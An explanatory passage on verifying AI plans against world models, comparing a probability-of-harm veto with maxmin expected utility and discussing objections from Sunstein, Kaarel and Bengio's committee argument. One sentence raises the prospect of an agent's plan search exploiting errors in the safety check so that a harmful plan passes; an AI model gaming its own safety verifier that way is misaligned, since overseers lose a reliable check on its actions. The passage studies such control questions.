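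The verifier has to compare the plan with doing nothing inside each model, because comparing only their worst cases could miss an increase in risk. Suppose doing nothing carried a 4% chance of harm under the first model and 0.1% under the third. Both options would then have a worst case of 4%, but if the third model were right, the plan would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 4%.

Dalrymple's specification limits the chance that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This is stricter than comparing the total chance of harm with and without the system. If the barrier protects one town by flooding another, the plan could reduce the overall chance of harm from 9% to 4% and still have a 4% chance of harming people who would otherwise have been safe. Whether the designers should forbid that is an ethical question that more accurate models would not resolve.

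### How much safety is worth

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that eliminating the worst of the worst-case scenarios is generally a terrible rule for regulators, because it is likely to make people worse off. He makes exceptions, including one for Knightian uncertainty. Even then, he sees a problem with the rule if removing the danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. New technologies may also bring "miracles", huge benefits whose probability is just as hard to judge as that of a catastrophe.

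Sunstein's concern about lost gains applies even more to a veto than to maxmin expected utility. Suppose harm reduces utility by 1,000, the plan otherwise adds 100, and doing nothing is worth 0. Under the third model the plan is worth 100 − 40 = 60, so a maxmin planner accepts it. A veto with a 1% limit rejects it, however large its benefits.

Critics also question the promise that a plan will be safe "regardless of what the world is like". The AI safety researcher Kaarel objects that safety depends on how the designers divide their uncertainty between the set of models and the probabilities inside each model. A plan that passes a 1% limit on the probability of harm can still cause harm under every model. The search for a useful plan may also find one that passes only because the check contains an error. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit such errors.

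Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written world model lets regulators and the public challenge those assumptions. They also want society to decide which risks are acceptable. This is a good answer to the complaint that guarantees are never unconditional. It does not answer Sunstein's objection, because people who can see every assumption may still disagree about how much benefit to give up.

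His exception for Knightian uncertainty is also hard to apply to a check that uses posterior weights. A critic can ask why a designer who trusts the weights enough to exclude models doesn't trust them enough to take an average. Bengio and colleagues answer by describing a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote can approve a harmful action if that member is in the minority, but the most worried member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's. The veto therefore requires only a rough lower limit on the true theory's prior weight, while the average is reliable only if all the weights are about right. In the example, the average stays below 1% unless the third model deserves a weight above 22%, so justifying rejection of the plan on risk alone requires a reason to think the posterior understates that model's weight more than twentyfold.
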